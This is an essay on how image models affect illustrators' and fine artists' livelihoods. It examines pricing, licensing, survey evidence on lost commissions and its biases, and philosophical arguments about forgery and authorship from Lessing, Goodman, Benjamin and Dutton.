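# Do image models threaten illustrators and fine artists? Output, authorship and the value of art

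## Who makes pictures for a living, and what image models do

Illustrators and fine artists both make pictures for money, but they sell to different people in different ways. An illustrator mostly makes commercial art, pictures for a client's use such as book covers, advertising, packaging, games and stock images. A fine artist sells work as that of a named artist, usually through galleries, fairs and auctions. Plenty of people do both. Since 2022 the public has had access to image models, generative AI systems that make or edit pictures from a written prompt or from other pictures. They are cheap and widely used. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) that people create 4 billion images a week with its tools.

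### The kinds of paid work

Editorial illustration accompanies an article in a newspaper or magazine. The publication pays for it, and an art director chooses the illustrator, often for a recognisable style, though few readers look for the credit. Book publishers pay for covers and inside pictures. A children's picture book has the illustrator's name on the cover beside the writer's, and some parents look for other books by the same illustrator. A textbook illustrator often gets no credit, or at most a line at the back.

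In advertising, a brand pays for the picture, usually through an agency. The brand wants a picture that suits the campaign and causes no legal trouble. It cares who made the picture mainly when the maker is famous enough to add to the product's appeal.

Game and film studios pay concept artists to draw characters, costumes and places before anyone builds them. Many of these artists work on a salary or a fixed contract, and the studio normally owns what they draw. Audiences seldom see the drawings or learn who drew them. The art director cares who the artist is, because the artist also has to discuss the design and revise it.

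Stock images are ready-made pictures in an online library. A small business that needs a picture of a handshake searches for one and pays for permission to use it. It has as little reason as any buyer in the trade to ask who made the picture.

Private commissions come from individuals who want a portrait of, for example, their dog or their character from a role-playing game. Some have followed the artist online for years and want a drawing by that artist, while others only want a good likeness. Fans may also pay a monthly subscription, through a service such as Patreon, to see work early, get tutorials or support the artist. These subscribers pay mostly because of who the artist is.

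Collectors, museums and people who want something for their walls buy gallery art. When a work costs more than decoration would, its value depends almost entirely on who made it.

Few illustrators live off just one of these markets. The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* covers a survey of 1,500 illustrators. Darren Di Lieto, who compiled the survey, said that children's publishing was still strong and that prints were a good source of income for many. Private commissions and editorial work were also common. In a comment under the article, the illustrator Bob Staake credited his fifty-year career to working across magazines, advertising, packaging, books and greeting cards, so that a bad year in one could be a good year in another. Working across markets protects illustrators when those markets fall at different times, but it protects them much less against a technology that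 reaches most of them at once.

### Fees, licences, royalties and resale

In a commission, a client pays an artist to make a picture that follows a brief, the client's written and visual instructions. Artists usually charge a fee for the whole project. In Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (2026), 174 of the 342 illustrators who said how they charge named a project fee, and 41 named a day rate. One respondent explained that clients pay "for the artworks, not someone's time to do it", since some people draw quickly and others slowly.

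The British Copyright Council's *Illustrations* explains that illustrators generally keep the copyright and give the client a licence to reproduce the picture in a defined way, for a set time and in a set territory. A publisher might get the right to use a drawing on a book cover in the UK for two years. The *Guide to copyright and licensing* from the illustration agency Folio Art describes the price as a negotiation over both the work of making the picture and the terms of the licence. An illustrator can therefore be paid more than once for the same picture. The Informed Illustrator (2026) describes a client who licenses an illustration for the United States only and later pays to widen the licence. Buying the copyright itself costs the client far more. One of Creative Boom's respondents said it roughly triples the fee, though she often gives way on the point. An illustrator who loses a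 commission to an AI image may therefore lose some later income as well as the fee.

A royalty is a share of each sale. Stock libraries pay the contributor part of what each customer pays for a licence. Book publishers often pay an advance, then pay more only once the royalties earned exceed it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a picture-book illustrator gets an advance of £5,000 and a royalty of 5% on a £10 book. Each copy earns 50p, so the illustrator gets no further money until more than 10,000 copies have sold.

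A gallery usually takes a new work on consignment, finds a buyer and splits the price with the artist, commonly half and half. If a painting sells for £4,000, the artist gets about £2,000. If the collector then sells it at auction ten years later for £40,000, the collector keeps that money, less the auction house's fees. British law would give an eligible artist a 4% resale royalty, or £1,600, and American federal law would give nothing. Auction records are therefore poor evidence of what an artist earns, though they are good evidence of what buyers think of the artist. A high auction price can still raise the artist's income indirectly, by letting the gallery ask more for the next new work.

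Most people who make pictures for a living earn little from it. *New Report* (2024), from CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, gives a median self-employed income of £12,500 in 2023 for people whose main occupation was visual art. The survey reached 1,451 artists in the UK and pooled illustrators with photographers and fine artists, so the figure is only a rough guide to illustrators' incomes. The median had fallen by nearly half in real terms since 2010. Image models were in public use for only the last year or so of that period, so they can hardly account for most of the fall. The researchers pointed to the pandemic and Brexit.

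### How an image model makes a picture

Developers start with a very large collection of captioned pictures. They compress a picture into a smaller grid of numbers, mix in random noise, and give the noisy version and its caption to a neural network, which predicts how to get from the noise back to the picture. They adjust the network slightly after each error. After a vast number of repetitions, the network can start from pure noise and a prompt, and remove the noise in steps until it has a new picture that fits the prompt. Microsoft's Mage Team (2026), in *Mage-Flow*, described a fairly small model of this type, with 4 billion adjustable numbers. After the main training, the team tuned it towards pictures that follow the prompt and look good to people. They then produced a fast version that needs only four steps and makes an image in 0.59 seconds on a single data-centre chip.

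Companies tend to describe their training data in general terms. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* lists publicly available material from the internet, material from partners, and material that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate. The public internet includes many artists' portfolios, and most of those artists never agreed to this use of their work.

An image model needs no separate mechanism to imitate a style. If many captions contain the word "watercolour", or an artist's name, the network learns which colours, edges and shapes tend to go with it, and using the same word in a prompt makes those features more likely in a new picture. A user can also supply a picture in place of the word. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises users to say what to take from the reference picture, such as its palette or texture, and to describe the new subject separately.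 Its example uses a piece of pixel art as the style reference for a picture of a man on a motorcycle. The result can share a style with the reference without repeating any part of it. In the UK, as the British Copyright Council notes, copyright does not protect a style, even a distinctive one.

The models of 2022 could already make a striking single picture, but they were much worse at the routine parts of a commission. A client who wanted to change only a hat usually had to generate the whole scene again, with no guarantee that the rest would stay the same. According to *Mage-Flow*, the methods then available for changing one part of a picture often needed a separate round of computation for each image. Lettering tended to come out as gibberish, a weakness that *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Images with GPT Image 1.5 and Faster Edits* calls long-standing. A character who appeared in one picture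 had a different face in the next.

By late 2026 developers had gone a long way towards fixing all of this. A user of OpenAI's current model can circle a striped vase in a photograph of a kitchen and ask for it to be solid cobalt blue, while keeping the dried flowers in it unchanged. An advertiser can put a slogan in quotation marks and ask for it to appear exactly once. The company's guide also shows how to start a children's book, using one prompt to create a watercolour of a small forest hero in a green hooded tunic and a second prompt, with that picture as a reference, to show the same hero freeing a squirrel from a fallen tree. *Edit Model*, a help page from the rival service Midjourney, describes making new scenes from up to four reference pictures. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* reported that one OpenAI model can produce up to eight pictures with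 the same characters and objects from a single prompt, whereas users previously had to prompt for each picture and fit the set together themselves.

Most of these accounts come from the companies that sell the models, so they show what the tools can do more reliably than how often they do it. OpenAI also tells users to check the spelling and look for details that have drifted after several edits, and Midjourney says that features can get mixed up between characters. Somebody still has to judge whether the picture is good enough. But revisions, lettering and consistent characters are much of what clients used to need an illustrator for after the first good sketch.

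### Output, authorship and lost work

A clinic that needs a leaflet diagram showing how to use an inhaler is buying output, meaning the picture itself, judged only by how it looks and what it can be used for. The diagram has to be correct, clear and the right size, and patients won't ask who drew it. A collector who buys a signed drawing by an artist she admires is paying for authorship, the fact that a particular person conceived the work and answers for it, whether or not that person made it by hand. If she later learns that somebody else drew it and forged the signature, the drawing loses most of its value even though it looks the same. (Who counts as the author in law is a separate matter.) Most paid pictures lie somewhere between these two cases. For example, a magazine that hires an illustrator for a well-known style wants some of each.

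An image model supplies output, but whether that takes work from anyone depends on what the buyer would otherwise have done. Substitution is a buyer taking an AI image in place of one a person would have been paid to make. The clinic's diagram is a substitute if the clinic would otherwise have paid an illustrator, but nobody lost a commission if it would have printed the leaflet without a diagram. Very few of those 4 billion images a week can have replaced a paid picture, because people never commissioned pictures on anything like that scale, so the count alone is almost no evidence of how much work has been lost.

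Crowding out means that artists produce less or leave because AI images take their buyers or the attention they depend on. It can happen even when no client chooses between a person and a model. For example, a stock library might fill with AI images until a photographer's or illustrator's pictures sink to the tenth page of the search results. Their sales fall, and they stop uploading.

Either effect is hard to measure, because illustrators can lose work for reasons unrelated to AI. Economists often use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group over the same period. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a website's monthly listings for illustration jobs fell from 200 to 140 after image models arrived, while its listings for mural painters, who still have to paint walls in person, fell from 200 to 180. Economists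 using this method would assume that a weak economy would have reduced illustration listings by 20 anyway, and would attribute the remaining drop of 40 to the models.

This method works only if mural painting is a fair comparison. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, from the Association for Cultural Economics International, applies it to artists' jobs and earnings, and states the assumption that without generative AI, the more exposed and the less exposed artistic occupations "would have moved similarly". If publishers were already cutting their illustration budgets for other reasons, the method would wrongly attribute those cuts to the models too. It can also understate the models' effect. Illustrators short of work might take up mural painting and push down pay there, so a study of pay would find too small a gap. Checking whether the two groups moved together in earlier years helps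 with the first problem but does little for the second.

Most people who disagree about whom image models harm hold one of three views. The first is that illustrators lose work to the models, because many clients only ever needed a usable picture and can now get one in seconds. The second is that an established artist's value rests on authorship and reputation, which a model doesn't supply. Reputation here means what buyers, critics and institutions have come to believe about the artist from earlier work and recognition. The third is that cheaper images enlarge the market, so more people and businesses use pictures and some of the new demand reaches human artists.

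## The case that image models take illustrators' work

The best-organised supporters of the view that image models take illustrators' work are in Britain. In January 2026 the Association of Illustrators, a trade body, published *Brave New World? Justice for Creators in the Age of GenAI* with the Society of Authors, the Association of Photographers, the Independent Society of Musicians and the actors' union Equity. All five belong to the Creators' Rights Alliance, a coalition that campaigns for creators. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* quotes Rachel Hill, chief executive of the Association of Illustrators, who described creators as "pushed into competition with systems built on their own intellectual property".

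Hill's phrase contains an economic claim, that illustrators lose work to the models, and a moral one, that companies built the models from illustrators' pictures without asking. Campaigners usually make both claims together, but evidence for one does little to support the other.

### From a usable picture to a lost commission

The economic argument goes roughly like this:

1. Many clients need a picture that does a job, and they don't mind who makes it.
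2. An image model can give them one in seconds, for almost nothing.
3. So the client either stops commissioning the picture or offers the illustrator less for it.

Some clients fit this description. *The Market for Imperfection*, published in the newsletter AI Central, places much website and advertising art at the commodity end of the market, "where generic images serve generic purposes". It predicts that illustrators in the middle of the market, whose work is competent but forgettable, will be squeezed. Most people who reject the argument accept that such clients exist but dispute how much of the trade depends on them.

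Stock libraries sold cheap pictures long before 2022, but a stock picture shows only what its maker chose to draw. A publisher who needed a picture of a girl with a red umbrella and a three-legged dog would probably not have found one, and would have had to hire an illustrator. An image model can make a picture to fit that brief. In the Irish Times article *'It really is a war'* (2025), Flynn, an illustrator who has worked for Disney and the New Yorker over 25 years, said that social media had already produced "a glut" of images, and that AI goes further because it can generate pictures to order.

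Image models could also lower the fees paid by clients who never use an AI image. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a brewery wants a picture for a beer label. An illustrator charges £600, and the brewery expects her picture to bring in £1,100 in extra sales, so hiring her leaves it £500 better off. Then someone in the office makes a weaker picture with an image model. It would bring in only £700 but costs just £40 in staff time, so using it would leave the brewery £660 better off. To keep the job, the illustrator now has to charge less than £440. If she can't live on that for three days' work, the brewery uses the model. If she accepts, she keeps the commission but loses more than a quarter of her fee.

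In general, the most a client will pay an illustrator is the cost of an AI picture plus the extra value the client places on the illustrator's. For the brewery that is £40 plus £400, or £440. So the model can reduce the illustrator's income without matching her work, and it reduces it further as it improves. If next year's model makes a label worth £900 to the brewery, the most it will pay her drops to £240. But a brewery whose customers collect her labels will go on paying £600 if her picture is worth £2,000 to it.

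The fees paid by clients who would never use AI images can also fall. Illustrators who lose lower-paid jobs will look for better-paid ones, and some will undercut the illustrators who have those jobs now.

Some clients assume that a freelancer will use AI and therefore needs less time and money. According to The Asia Business Daily's *"Just Use ChatGPT"... Japanese Freelance Writers Facing Wage Cuts*, clients in Japan told writers to use ChatGPT and charge half price. An illustrator who refuses to use image models faces the same demand and can meet it only by working faster.

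### The complaint about consent and pay

The moral complaint about how companies train image models does not depend on whether illustrators have lost income. *Brave New World?* sets out its demands under the acronym CLEAR, which the law firm Wiggin summarises in *AI and Copyright*. The demands are that companies get a creator's consent before training a model on a work, pay for a licence, build datasets only from lawfully licensed works, and disclose what they used. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen, who is among those suing three AI companies over training, asked for "credit, consent, and compensation" in the San Antonio Observer's *Artists and Illustrators Speak Out*.

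One of the report's examples is Chris Haughton, who makes children's picture books. Publishers Weekly reports that Haughton used Midjourney to create "a squirrel in the style of Chris Haughton", and that the cover of his book *A Bit Lost* appeared 88 times in one dataset. Wiggin cites the report's figure that 99% of some 10,000 creators say companies scraped their work without consent. Few of them can have checked, but it is a reasonable guess for anyone with a public portfolio.

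If a developer trained its model only on pictures whose makers had agreed and been paid, the moral complaint against it would disappear, but the brewery's cost calculation would stay the same. Licence payments would give some illustrators a new source of income, but they would go to people whose pictures were used in training, who are not necessarily the ones losing commissions. A graduate with no published work would get no licence payment and would still compete with the model for a first job, which is also how many illustrators start to become known.

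The problems of consent and lost work overlap when a model copies an individual's style. The Freelance's *Tell your MP now about the Brave New World of 'AI'* mentions an illustrator in the report who developed a style for a client and then saw AI replicate it. If the client can get that style from a model, the illustrator's earlier work has helped make them unnecessary. Paul W Fleming, Equity's general secretary, called this kind of competition "particularly galling" in The Stage. The copy may still be a poor substitute. The San Antonio Observer quotes Hollie Mengert, a Los Angeles illustrator who found a model of her style in 2022 and said its pictures "lacked emotion".

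### What British illustrators report

The main evidence for the economic claim comes from the Association of Illustrators' own survey. In 2026 it heard from 549 illustrators, and 46% said that they had lost work because a client chose to use generative AI. The figure for 2025 was 32%. The association argued, in The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds*, that AI is also changing how commissions are "structured, valued and carried out". The Beijing newspaper 新京报, in *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), drew on that article for a detailed account of the results:

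| What illustrators reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Lost work because a client chose generative AI | 46% |
| Earned less from illustration over the past 12 months | more than half |
| Received AI images in a client's brief or mood board | 62% |
| Had a request to copy, alter or redraw an AI image | 36% |
| Came under pressure to accept a lower fee | 31% |
| Had a request to deliver sooner | 27% |

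Some illustrators report large losses. Among those who knew that they had lost work to AI and could estimate the amount, more than half put the loss at £2,500 or more over 12 months. Four in ten put it at £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter at £10,000 or more. The median income of British visual artists in 2023 was £12,500, according to University of Glasgow researchers, so a loss of £2,500 would be a fifth of a year's income for an illustrator near that median.

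The fall in incomes is much weaker evidence that image models take illustrators' work. As 新京报 describes the question, illustrators reported whether their income had fallen, and could answer yes whatever the reason. The association itself warned against blaming AI for all of illustrators' difficulties, since they also face a weak economy and long-running cuts to creative budgets. In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, the watercolour illustrator Willa Gebbie lists agencies that lost contracts, publications that closed, and digital magazines that moved to social media content too quick for her style. The same article quotes somebody who remembers covers paying around £450 fifteen years ago and now gets offers of £350. Image models were not in public use for most of those fifteen years, so they cannot account for all of that decline.

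The figures on briefs are harder to blame on the economy. A client who sends an AI image with the brief has already made some of the decisions that an illustrator used to make, such as the composition, the pose and the colours. In Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026), one artist recalls a client who asked her to recreate an AI image in her own style. In Spilled's *Concept artists say AI-generated reference images are adding work*, concept artists describe clients who grow attached to the exact image, even if the costume in it makes no sense from behind, so the artist has to spend time moving the design away from it. Corrêa de Brito (2026), in *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho*, reports that comics artists in the survey had lost jobs to AI and had also taken jobs refining its output.

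When a client hires an illustrator to redraw an AI image, the illustrator loses work, but nobody would count it as a lost commission because the client still hires a person. The illustrator gets only the part of the work that the model does badly, and the client may well have set a lower fee because they thought of the picture as half finished.

### Did losses really rise between 2025 and 2026?

The rise from 32% to 46% in one year is striking, but the association did not draw its 549 respondents at random. In a random sample of that size, chance would seldom move the result by more than about four percentage points, so it would be an unlikely explanation for the rise.

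The survey recruited through an open invitation, the Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*. Before reaching the first question, illustrators read that some of their colleagues were already seeing reduced fees, shorter deadlines, AI images in briefs and imitation of their styles. They also read that the association would use the data in campaigning and in talks with the government, and that "the more illustrators respond, the stronger the evidence becomes". The association also invited responses from people whom AI had not affected at all, but an illustrator with plenty of work has less reason to spend ten minutes on a survey than one who has just lost a client. Because the association asked people to pass the link on to agents, teachers and graduates, nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't respond.

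Recruitment could explain the whole rise if illustrators who had lost work were nearly twice as likely to answer as everyone else, and if no such imbalance had affected the 2025 figure. Suppose that 2,000 illustrators saw the invitation and that the true share who had lost work was still 32%, or 640 people. If 36% of those 640 replied, and only 20% of the other 1,360, the association would have received about 230 replies from people who had lost work and 272 from people who hadn't, and would have announced a figure of 46%. But an imbalance probably affected the 2025 figure too, because people with a grievance had the same reasons to answer then. Some of the rise is therefore probably real, though its exact size is much less certain.

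The mix of respondents may have changed too. 新京报 reports that 60% of illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, against 36% of the rest. For those figures to average 46%, about 42% of respondents must have placed themselves in such a group. If only half as many had done so in 2025, that alone would have made the earlier figure about five points lower. The association's report also drew on a 2025 survey of 5,000 people. If the 32% comes from that survey, the later sample was about a ninth of the size, which makes a change in the mix more likely.

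According to the press reports, the figure is the share of illustrators who had ever lost work to AI. Such a share tends to rise even when losses slow down, because anyone who lost work in 2024 still counts in later years. If the same people had answered in both years, the rise would mean that about a fifth of those who had not yet lost work to AI did so during the year. That would still be serious, but it is quite different from 46% of illustrators losing work in 2026.

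An older survey fits the upward trend. The Society of Authors surveyed its members and other authors in January 2024, and the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024) reports that 26% of illustrators had already lost work. The survey had 787 responses in all, according to downthetubes' *Society of Authors survey reveals a third of translators*, but many came from writers and translators, so the 26% is based on a fairly small number of illustrators.

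The same 26% appears two years later in *Brave New World?*. Publishers Weekly reports it as the share of the society's illustrators who had commissions cancelled or redirected, and gives 36% for literary translators. The 36% also matches the 2024 result for translators, so the coalition appears to have reused the old figures. Reading them as 2026 measurements would wrongly suggest that losses among illustrators had not changed.

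### How an illustrator knows why a job went

Illustrators sometimes learn from a client that they have lost work to AI. The Japan Times (2023) quotes a creator who said in an early survey that they lost a contract "because I was told AI can generate pictures instantly". An illustrator may also see an AI image where a magazine used to print her drawings.

More often, clients stop getting in touch without saying why. An illustrator interviewed by Creative Boom used to get regular enquiries on Instagram about album covers and beer labels, but said that "this past year, it's been a ghost town". Those clients might be using image models, but they might equally have less money or have hired somebody else, and he has no way to find out. If a survey asks illustrators in his position whether they have lost work to image models, they have to guess or skip the question.

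The guesses can be too high or too low. An illustrator who blames AI for a magazine that was closing anyway inflates the figure. One who never hears from a small publisher because it went straight to an image model doesn't know there was a job to report. People who have given up illustration are also less likely to fill in a survey for working illustrators. Creative Boom also spoke to Tom Parsons, for example, who got tired of clients disappearing and now teaches art.

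The number of illustrators who report losing work to AI is also a poor guide to the number of commissions lost. If a charity asks four illustrators to quote for a poster and then uses an image model, all four can truthfully report a loss, though only one commission has gone. The count can also be too low, because an illustrator who lost eleven commissions is counted only once.

Estimates of lost income involve even more guesswork, because people have to imagine what they would have earned. The Association of Photographers' surveys have produced confusing results. Wiggin gives £14,000 as the average loss that photographers reported in *Brave New World?*, while the association's press release for the launch, *Brave New World?* (2026), gives about £35,000 from a survey a year later. According to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026), photographers who answered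 the newer survey also reported a 10% rise in income. Both could be true if they would otherwise have earned even more. But the press release announced that income was "down by 142%", which is impossible. The association seems to have mistaken a 142% rise in reported losses for a fall in income. The mistake doesn't show that photographers' losses are imaginary, but it is a good reason to check the original survey question before repeating a campaign's numbers.

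### Evidence from America and Japan

Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) vetted respondents more carefully for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, a survey of 378 artists conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. They recruited 35 at a professional convention or through artists they trusted. The other 343 came through social media and had to supply evidence, such as a portfolio, before receiving a personal link to the survey. Most lived in the United States, and only 14 lived in the United Kingdom. The group included illustrators, designers, animators and tattoo artists, and three-quarters of those who answered the question made their living mainly from art.

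Four in five of the artists Jiang and colleagues surveyed believed that they were competing with generative AI, and 90% said that it had reduced their opportunities to earn. Fewer, 54%, reported harm to their income, while 43% were neutral. The gap suggests that many artists see the market worsening before their own earnings have fallen, or that they count opportunities they would never have taken up. On deadlines, 33% said that clients or employers expected work sooner, and 65% had seen no change. The 33% is close to the 27% in the British survey, which lends the finding some support because the two groups of researchers found their respondents separately.

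The comments also suggest that the type of client matters. One illustrator said that publishers firmly discouraged AI while advertisers were less strict. Another survived on a single freelance contract "so hyper specific it is difficult to replace". A third had gained customers because the spread of AI art had shown how much people cared about handmade things.

Checking portfolios keeps out impostors, but it doesn't bring in contented artists who see no point in a survey about AI. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that telling participants the study was about AI's effects on the workplace may have attracted people with stronger and more negative views.

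A much larger survey, which the Freelance League of Japan ran online in October 2025, found a far lower figure. About 12% of the 24,991 respondents had lost income to generative AI over the past year, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. Of all respondents, 9.3% had lost between a tenth and a half of their income, and 2.7% had lost more than half. Those affected said clients had pushed for shorter deadlines and lower fees, much as British illustrators reported.

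Most of the difference between Japan's 12% and Britain's 46% probably comes from the question each survey asked. An illustrator who earns £30,000 and loses one £400 job belongs in the British 46%, but she would fall in neither of the Japanese bands because she lost little more than 1% of her income. Just over half of the British respondents who could estimate their losses had lost £2,500 or more, which is at least a tenth of income for anyone earning up to £25,000. If those who gave estimates were typical of everyone who had lost work, about a quarter of all British respondents had lost that much, and many of them would qualify in Japan too. This rough conversion narrows the gap from nearly four to one to about two to one.

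The surveys also sampled different people. Automaton's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI "a serious threat"* reports that 54.2% of the Japanese respondents were illustrators and 15% were manga artists. More than a quarter did not draw for a living, and if AI had hurt them less, they would have lowered the average. The Japanese survey also took place earlier, before some of the improvements that made image models better at following a brief. Campaigning is less likely to explain the difference, because the Freelance League and the British association were both lobbying their governments for labels and payments.

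The results of a smaller Japanese survey fall in between. The newspaper Nikkei and Japan's Freelance Association questioned about 300 illustrators, designers and other visual creators in March and April 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that 22% said generative AI had reduced their income over the past year, 9% said it had increased it, and 49% reported no change. Those who had lost income could give more than one reason; 40% said clients had replaced orders with AI, the most common answer, and 24% blamed competitors who used it. An illustrator can therefore lose a commission to another illustrator who uses an image model, in which case the client still pays someone for the work.

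In these surveys, fear of AI is much more common than reported losses. In the Freelance League's survey, 88.6% called generative AI a threat to their livelihood, about seven times the share who had lost income. A British university survey of creative workers, summarised in the QM Centre for Creative Collaboration's *Key Findings*, likewise found people more pessimistic about what AI would do than about what it had done so far. They may be right, but figures about threats and jobs "at risk" measure expectations and should be kept separate from figures about jobs already lost.

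### Images that nobody would have commissioned

An obvious objection is that most AI images don't replace illustrators' work. Almost nobody who asks a model for a picture of their cat would otherwise have hired an illustrator, and a café that puts an AI picture on its menu may have had no pictures on it before.

Illustrators could still lose a lot of work even if very few AI images replace paid commissions. If one in a million of the 4 billion images that people make each week with OpenAI's tools replaced a commission, illustrators would lose 4,000 commissions a week, or more than 200,000 a year. That rate is hypothetical, and the real one could be far higher or lower. But illustrators produce so few images compared with AI tools that even a tiny share of AI images could replace enough commissions to ruin the trade.

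Illustrators can also reply that the surveys were about jobs. The 46% said that a client had chosen AI and that they had lost work as a result, which excludes the Victorian cat and the café that never had an illustrator. AI can also lower fees without anyone generating an image. If the brewery negotiates the illustrator down to £440 by mentioning what a model could do, she loses £160, and a count of generated pictures won't include that loss.

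The objection still has some force. A client with £100 to spend might be quoted £400 and make the picture with a model instead. The illustrator would see a job lost to AI, but without the model the client might have raised the money, found a cheaper illustrator or gone without a picture. Only the client knows which, and these surveys asked illustrators. Freelance hiring records offer a better check because they show how many jobs clients posted before and after image models arrived.

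## The case that an artist's value lies in authorship, not in making images

Anny Shaw, a British writer on the art market, thinks it "improbable that AI will entirely replace artists". In a July 2026 article for Art Basel, she argues that the art market "has long attached value to scarcity, authorship, and reputation". She expects buyers to prize all three even more as AI images flood the internet. Art Basel runs some of the world's largest art fairs, so it has an interest in buyers agreeing with her.

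Even if Shaw is right and collectors keep valuing authorship, most artists could earn less, and she warns of a market that concentrates money on a few famous names. Her claim also covers only people who buy art as art, not a clinic that needs an inhaler diagram.

Of her three qualities, scarcity supports the claim least. Anyone can print an AI image once and delete the file, which makes the print unique, but hardly anybody will want it. Reputation matters a great deal, but only if people care who made things, so the claim rests mainly on authorship.

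If two pictures look the same, why should anyone care who made them? In *Artificial Authenticity*, Amy Adler (2023) asks why people still spend fortunes on originals when perfect copies cost next to nothing. If the answer is only habit or snobbery, the preference could fade as people grow up with AI images, and artists would lose whatever protection it gives them. A preference based on good reasons would probably last longer. Philosophers debated whether such reasons exist long before there were image models, mostly in discussions of forgery.

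### Two drawings that look the same

Suppose an illustrator, Nadia, makes a pencil drawing of her father asleep in a hospital chair, a week before he dies. A stranger asks an image model for a pencil drawing of an old man asleep in a hospital chair, and a plotter, a machine that moves a pencil across paper, draws the result. By coincidence, the two drawings match line for line, and nobody can tell them apart by looking. Is there any reason to prefer Nadia's?

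The philosopher Alfred Lessing, in *What is wrong with a forgery?* (1965), would have said there is no aesthetic reason, meaning none to do with how the drawings look. His main example was the Dutch forger Han van Meegeren, whose story Denis Dutton also tells in *Artistic Crimes*. Critics had ignored van Meegeren's own paintings, so he set out to fool them with a fake Vermeer. He crushed lapis lazuli for the blue, painted on old canvases and worked out how to crack the surface convincingly. In 1937 a leading expert called the result, *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus*, "the masterpiece of Johannes Vermeer of Delft".

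Van Meegeren went on to paint more than a dozen fakes, and nobody detected them by eye. One turned up after the war in Hermann Göring's collection. The Dutch authorities accused van Meegeren of selling a national treasure to the enemy, and he defended himself by confessing that he had painted it, which some critics refused to believe.

Lessing argued that the confession changed nothing anyone could see. If the *Emmaus* picture was beautiful before, it was just as beautiful afterwards, and calling it worse because it was a fake was snobbery. By the same reasoning, Nadia's drawing and the plotter's are equally good. That needn't worry Nadia much, because people pay for things for many reasons besides how they look. Her brother would pay a lot for her sheet and nothing for the other one. But if Lessing is right, a collector who prefers her sheet can't say it is better to look at.

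Nelson Goodman attacked the idea of "just looking" in *Arte y autenticidad*, the Spanish translation of a chapter from his 1968 book *Languages of Art*. He imagined Rembrandt's *Lucretia* beside a copy so good that he couldn't see any difference. Knowing which was which would still matter to him, because it would be evidence of a difference that he might learn to see. People who can't tell twins apart begin to do so once they know which twin is which. So the knowledge gives him a reason to treat looking now as practice, and it changes what he compares and searches for.

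The history of van Meegeren's fakes supports this. Today even amateurs can see that they aren't Vermeers. According to Goodman, every fake the experts accepted became part of their idea of a Vermeer, which made the next one easier to accept. Once the fakes were separated from the real Vermeers and grouped together, their resemblance to each other was plain. *Forgery and Aesthetic Understanding* argues that undetected forgeries may do much more harm than philosophers have recognised, because most philosophers looked only at the harm to the forged work itself. A living illustrator could suffer in a similar way. If hundreds of AI imitations circulate under Nadia's name, people's idea of her style will come partly from the model's version of it.

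Goodman's argument doesn't show that an original is better than a copy, and he never claimed it did. He thought Rembrandt's copy of a painting by Pieter Lastman might well be better than the original.

The argument also depends on the possibility of a hidden difference. Goodman thought that nobody could ever rule one out for two paintings, because no instrument could compare them in every light and from every angle. But anyone can check whether two digital illustrations have files that match number for number, and if they do, even the best-trained eye can't find a difference. Knowing that Nadia made one of them might still help a viewer learn what her drawings have in common, but anyone who prefers her file to the model's needs a reason other than how it looks.

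### What people value in an author

People who say they value authorship can mean different things. They may want an object the artist touched, or a recognised name. They may admire the artist's achievement or originality, or care about what the artist was communicating.

The German critic Walter Benjamin gave the best-known account of how an original artwork differs from a copy in *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*, written in the mid-1930s. A painting exists in one place and has one history, which includes who owned it, where it hung and how its surface aged. Benjamin called the authority that comes from this the painting's aura, and held that even a perfect reproduction lacks it. He thought photographs had no aura in the same sense, because a photographer can make any number of prints from a negative and there is no point in asking which one is authentic.

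Benjamin largely welcomed the loss of aura, though people often quote him in defence of originals. He traced aura to religious ritual and hoped that film and photography could serve a mass political audience instead. But he underestimated collectors. Where technology has abolished the original, a new one has tended to emerge in the market. Collectors now pay extra for early prints and numbered editions of photographs, and Adler discusses buyers of NFTs, digital certificates of ownership for pictures that anyone can copy.

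The plotter's sheet is also a single object with its own history, though a less interesting one, so uniqueness alone doesn't favour Nadia. Only her sheet has had contact with her and with that room. Some buyers would care very much about this, but it does little for most illustrators, because most commercial art has no such object. If Nadia had drawn her father on a tablet for a magazine, her hand would have touched only the glass, and every reader would have received a copy.

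Goodman called an art autographic if even an exact duplicate doesn't count as the genuine work, as in painting. Music and poetry are allographic, meaning that any accurate copy is genuine. A new edition of Gray's "Elegy" is as genuine as the manuscript because anyone can check it letter by letter, but paintings have no notation that would allow such a check. A digital illustration is much closer to the "Elegy" than to a painting like *Lucretia*. Yet people care a great deal about who wrote a poem, so authorship can matter even when there is no original object to own.

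### Achievement and originality

Dutton thought that Lessing had misdescribed what people are looking at. He imagined a listener called Smith who loves a recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Études* for the pianist's dazzling speed. A friend tells Smith that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the recording. The sound hasn't changed, but Smith loses his enthusiasm. Dutton thought this disappointment was legitimate, because Smith had believed he was hearing a person do something very difficult, and nobody had done it.

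Dutton argues that every work of art is partly a performance, even a painting whose maker died centuries ago. In his example, convention required fifteenth-century Italian painters to give the Virgin a red robe and a blue cloak, colours that are hard to harmonise. Ghirlandaio made the cloak smaller and greyer, while Filippino Lippi let it cover the robe completely. A viewer who doesn't know the rule can enjoy the colours but will miss how each painter solved the problem. On this account, forgery is wrong because it misrepresents what somebody achieved. Van Meegeren showed skill in imitating a seventeenth-century style in the twentieth century, but his achievement was different from Vermeer's.

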